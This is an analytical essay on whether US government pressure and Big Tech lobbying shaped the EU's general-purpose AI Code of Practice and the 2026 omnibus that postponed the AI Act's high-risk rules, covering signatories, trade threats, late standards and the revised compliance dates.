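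All of these results can be explained without the US letter. But company lobbying and government pressure were connected. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies. "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience," he added. The letter probably repeated the companies' arguments because companies had made them to the administration. If so, its contribution would have been to show the Commission that a government that had threatened tariffs backed the demands of companies like Google and Meta.

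The companies also had better access to the drafters than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and lobby papers. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that they found model providers, including 15 US companies, attended dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Other participants in workshops were mostly limited to using emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform. Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

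His denial is hard to reconcile with the March draft, in which the chairs list "provider workshops" as part of the process. There was a reasonable case for holding them, since the providers would have to carry out the commitments and knew the most about their own models. CCIA, the technology lobby group, pointed out that providers made up only 5 percent of the participants, but a workshop with the drafters gives a provider much more influence than one comment among hundreds.

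Companies' access to the Commission may have mattered most as drafting came to a close. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving privileged access to a few leading US companies. If so, this was the most likely way for American pressure to affect the final text, and notes from meetings with those companies would be the best evidence of whether officials cited Washington when they asked for changes. On the public evidence, the companies' influence explains the softer provisions better than the letter does.

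### Who signed, and what happened next

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral agreed to sign. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's economic goals, but Google still feared the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign and said the code went far beyond the AI Act.

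Most of the leading American developers thus accepted a code that their government had opposed in draft. Some probably thought the final text had addressed enough of their objections. They also had to comply with the Act whether or not they signed, and signing gave them a more predictable way to do so.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for newer models since August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to King & Spalding's *No Stop the Clock for the EU AI Act*. Meta, which did not sign the code, is subject to the same enforcement powers as the companies that did.

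By then the US government had itself started to ask for early access to models. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice. This weakens the American complaint that the EU code is too burdensome, since at release the code mainly requires a written report to the AI Office, but the objection that a foreign regulator can fine American companies remains.

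## The trade deal and the delay of the AI Act

In early July 2025, the Commission ruled out any delay to the AI Act. On 19 November, it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months. Between those dates, the EU and the United States concluded a trade deal, and Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he disliked. But European governments and companies had started asking for a delay before the deal, and the technical standards that companies needed were late.

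### Late standards and calls for a pause

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them rigorously, keep them traceable and let humans oversee them, but it sets out these duties in broad terms. European standards bodies are responsible for turning them into technical specifications. If a company follows an official standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without a standard, the company has to work out what the law requires, and an authority may later disagree.

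By mid-2025 this work was far behind schedule, though not because of the United States. At a Commission press briefing in July, a journalist said that the standards would not be ready until the summer of 2026, just as the first rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start. Several governments had also not appointed the authorities that would enforce those rules, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

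In June, DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* discussed a possible delay. The law firm cited practical problems as a reason for it and expected the US letter against the code of practice to add to the pressure. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, and said the rules were "confusing" without common standards. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, said companies needed more time. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause.

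On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a "two-year 'clock-stop'" on parts of the Act, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports. Their companies included ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral AI. They wanted to delay both the high-risk rules and the duties for GPAI models.

Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, answered them the next day that there was "no grace period" and "no pause", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the dates into law and the Commission had to enforce them. The Commission could still propose changing the law, and he mentioned that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year. A journalist then pointed out that Virkkunen had told Politico that week that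 the Commission would decide on a pause the following month, depending on the standards, and Regnier did not contradict her.

The refusal was therefore weaker than it sounded. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, had been more open about the plan. According to CEPA, she insisted on the August 2025 deadline for general-purpose AI models but said officials were drafting a simplification package so that the later deadlines "don't bury companies" in red tape. In November the Commission did roughly what she had described.

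Some of the Act's supporters opposed reopening the text. Margrethe Vestager, the former commissioner who had steered it through the negotiations, thought changing it so soon would damage public trust. Axel Voss, who had lost the fight over the AI Liability Directive, warned that endless talk of rewrites created uncertainty.

### The joint statement of August 2025

Trump and von der Leyen agreed the outline of a trade deal in Scotland in July, and the two sides published the details on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The EU said it would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the United States would charge 15 percent on most European goods. The framework is not legally binding, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer*.

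Both sides also promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining "unjustified". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Neither side would charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA. Its only reference to AI is a European plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

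The negotiators were much more specific about green laws. For example, the EU promised to propose changes to the civil liability rules in its directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains. The negotiators could have written down a concession on the AI Act in the same way if they had agreed on one. They may have reached an understanding outside the text, but the statement is not evidence of one.

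The two sides soon disagreed about what counted as an unjustified barrier. On 25 August, Trump wrote that digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations" were all designed to harm or discriminate against American technology (Butler's *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025)). He threatened countries that kept such measures with substantial tariffs and limits on exports of American chips (Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). A Commission spokeswoman, Paula Pinho, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its own territory (Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025)).

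Trump referred to taxes, platform rules and competition rules. He also threatened countries that had digital "Rules, or Regulations" in general, which could include the AI Act. The threat over chips was serious for the Commission, which wanted to build large AI computing centres and had just announced that it would fill them with American hardware.

### "Engaging" with Washington

In September the Commission opened a consultation on its digital simplification package, and Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report had inspired the simplification agenda, suggested a pause in the AI Act. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a Parliament committee on 22 September that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". His statement did not rule out a partial moratorium.

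In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act amid intense pressure from large technology companies and the US government. In the article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, a senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to the AI Act and other digital laws while preparing the simplification package.

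The EU official's admission is the best evidence that Washington influenced the delay, since the official had little to gain by making it. But "engaging" could mean anything from explaining a plan to negotiating its contents, and the article does not report which changes the Americans requested or whether the Commission made any of them.

A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that officials were still discussing delays to "targeted parts" of the Act and that the Commission remained "fully behind" it, but did not address the contacts with Washington. At a briefing on 7 November, Regnier attributed the concerns about the Act to industry and member states. Asked about US pressure, he said the EU listened to concerns but that such decisions were not for a third country to make (Bloomberg, *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package*, 2025).

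Virkkunen gave the missing standards as the reason for changing the law. She said that companies needed the standards a year before the high-risk rules began, and that the Commission was looking for a way to create legal certainty without them (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*).

The drafts that leaked in early November were milder than the final proposal. They gave companies a one-year grace period from penalties, but Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that they did not postpone the AI rules themselves. On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available, for at most 16 months, as Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains.

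The Commission may therefore have decided on the longer delay quite late. The known pressure in those last days came from within Europe. The day before the proposal, France and Germany backed simplification at a summit in Berlin, where the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, hoped for a "big bold step" (Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025)). The Commission called the AI changes minor, but Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* cast doubt on that description and listed the United States among the sources of pressure.

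### Steel, platforms and a threat to Mistral

On 24 November, five days after the proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels. The EU wanted relief from a 50 percent US tariff on steel and aluminium. Lutnick said the two sides were discussing a rollback of EU tech rules in exchange for "a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). He told reporters that he wanted more "balanced" rules (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital*, 2025). Greer complained of "quite aggressive" enforcement and, according to European Newsroom's *US promises tariff deal on steel for balanced EU digital rules*, singled out the DMA.

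Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, answered that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Virkkunen defended the DSA and the DMA when she met the two Americans, but also went through her new plan to ease the AI and data rules, according to Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*. She evidently thought the plan might help in talks with Washington. The Commission could have used it that way even if it wrote the plan for other reasons.

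In early December the Commission fined Musk's X €120 million. On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office accused the EU of "discriminatory" lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies (TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers after EU fines*). It named nine companies, including SAP, Spotify, Siemens and Mistral. In July, Siemens and Mistral had asked for a delay to the AI Act.

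US officials never named the AI Act as the target of these demands. The August threat concerned taxes, platforms and competition, and the December threat was a response to taxes and fines. The November offer covered digital rules in general and included a specific complaint about the DMA. If the Commission meant the delay as a concession, it gained little from it, because US officials were threatening European companies again within a month.

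### A dispute over machines

Parliament and the Council had to finish work on the proposal before 2 August 2026, or the first high-risk rules would take effect as scheduled. They replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This addressed a weakness in the proposal. A summary of a Politico article in the Austrian economic chamber WKO's *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025) called the planned pause a widely recognised source of legal uncertainty, since companies could not tell when their duties would begin.

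The hardest question in April and May was how to regulate AI in industrial products, for which Germany wanted lighter rules. A manufacturer that builds AI into a machine has to follow the EU's machinery law, and under the original AI Act it would also have had to meet the high-risk rules directly. German industry saw this as double regulation. Opponents worried that exempting one product after another would remove much of what the high-risk rules were meant to cover.

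A second round of talks failed, and Virkkunen said she was "very confident" of a deal at the next round, on 6 May (Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*). Agence Europe dates the failure to 28 March, a Saturday, which is probably a mistake for 28 April. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that the negotiators reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours.

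The compromise took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Other products, such as medical devices, stayed under the AI Act, though the Commission may remove duties that duplicate equally protective product rules. The change mainly benefits companies that build machines, many of them German, rather than the American developers of large AI models.

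### What the omnibus changed

The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
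| Marking of AI-generated content, existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on sexual images of real people without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The first delay is exactly 16 months, the longest the Commission had proposed. Its effects will last longer than that, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that begins selling CV-ranking software in November 2027 can go on selling the same version for years without meeting them. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

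The bans were an addition to the Act. Spain had proposed a new prohibition, and Belgium supported its aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus, according to comments that governments sent to the Council of the EU. The final text bans tools made to produce such material. It also bans general image generators if people can easily and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

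The omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The office is now the sole enforcer of the Act for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and for most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model. The latter should include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. American companies may prefer one regulator to 27, but the Trump administration probably did not ask for this change, since it was complaining about aggressive enforcement from Brussels.

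The omnibus changed very little for GPAI models, the subject of the US letter in April 2025. Their providers kept the same duties, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk. However, legislators removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a formal legal act. They explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give signatories a presumption of conformity, though providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

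### Critics on both sides

More than 120 civil society organisations had warned in November that the Commission's digital package could become the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" (European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected to "a massive reopening" of core protections (The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies*). These criticisms covered the whole package, including changes to privacy law that are not in the AI omnibus. Michael O'Flaherty, the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, accepted that the Commission could combine rules more efficiently but urged it not to give in to "the very heavy tech lobby". When negotiators reached their deal in May, critics again told Reuters that Europe was caving in to Big Tech.

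These critics mostly blamed companies. Their complaint has some merit even if the standards really were late, because people harmed by a faulty hiring or credit system before December 2027 will not have the protection that legislators had promised for 2026.

The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents American companies in Brussels, wanted the November package to go further, calling it a strong first step with "more room for harmonisation" (AmCham EU's *Digital Omnibus*).

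### Would the delay have happened anyway?

The US Mission asked for a pause in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed one, so the request could have influenced the decision. But the joint statement and Trump's August threat cannot have started the process, because Virkkunen and Sioli were already discussing the later deadlines by July.

The contents of the omnibus fit the European explanation better. The United States had asked for a pause of the entire Act and objected in detail to the GPAI code, but the Commission postponed the high-risk rules, for which standards were missing, and left the GPAI duties unchanged. The leaked draft would have given existing generative AI systems an extra year to mark their output, which would have been valuable to the largest American developers, but legislators allowed only four months.

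The Commission could, however, have issued its own specifications or guidance in place of the late standards, so a 16-month delay was not inevitable. The omnibus itself lists the lateness of those specifications and guidance among the reasons for the delay. Postponing the rules was a political decision, and officials who feared a trade war had one more reason to make it. But several governments and dozens of Europe's largest companies had already asked for a delay, so the Commission would probably have proposed some delay without US pressure. That pressure could more plausibly have affected the length of the delay. A record of the talks the EU official described, and of why the draft changed between 10 and 19 November, would show whether it did.
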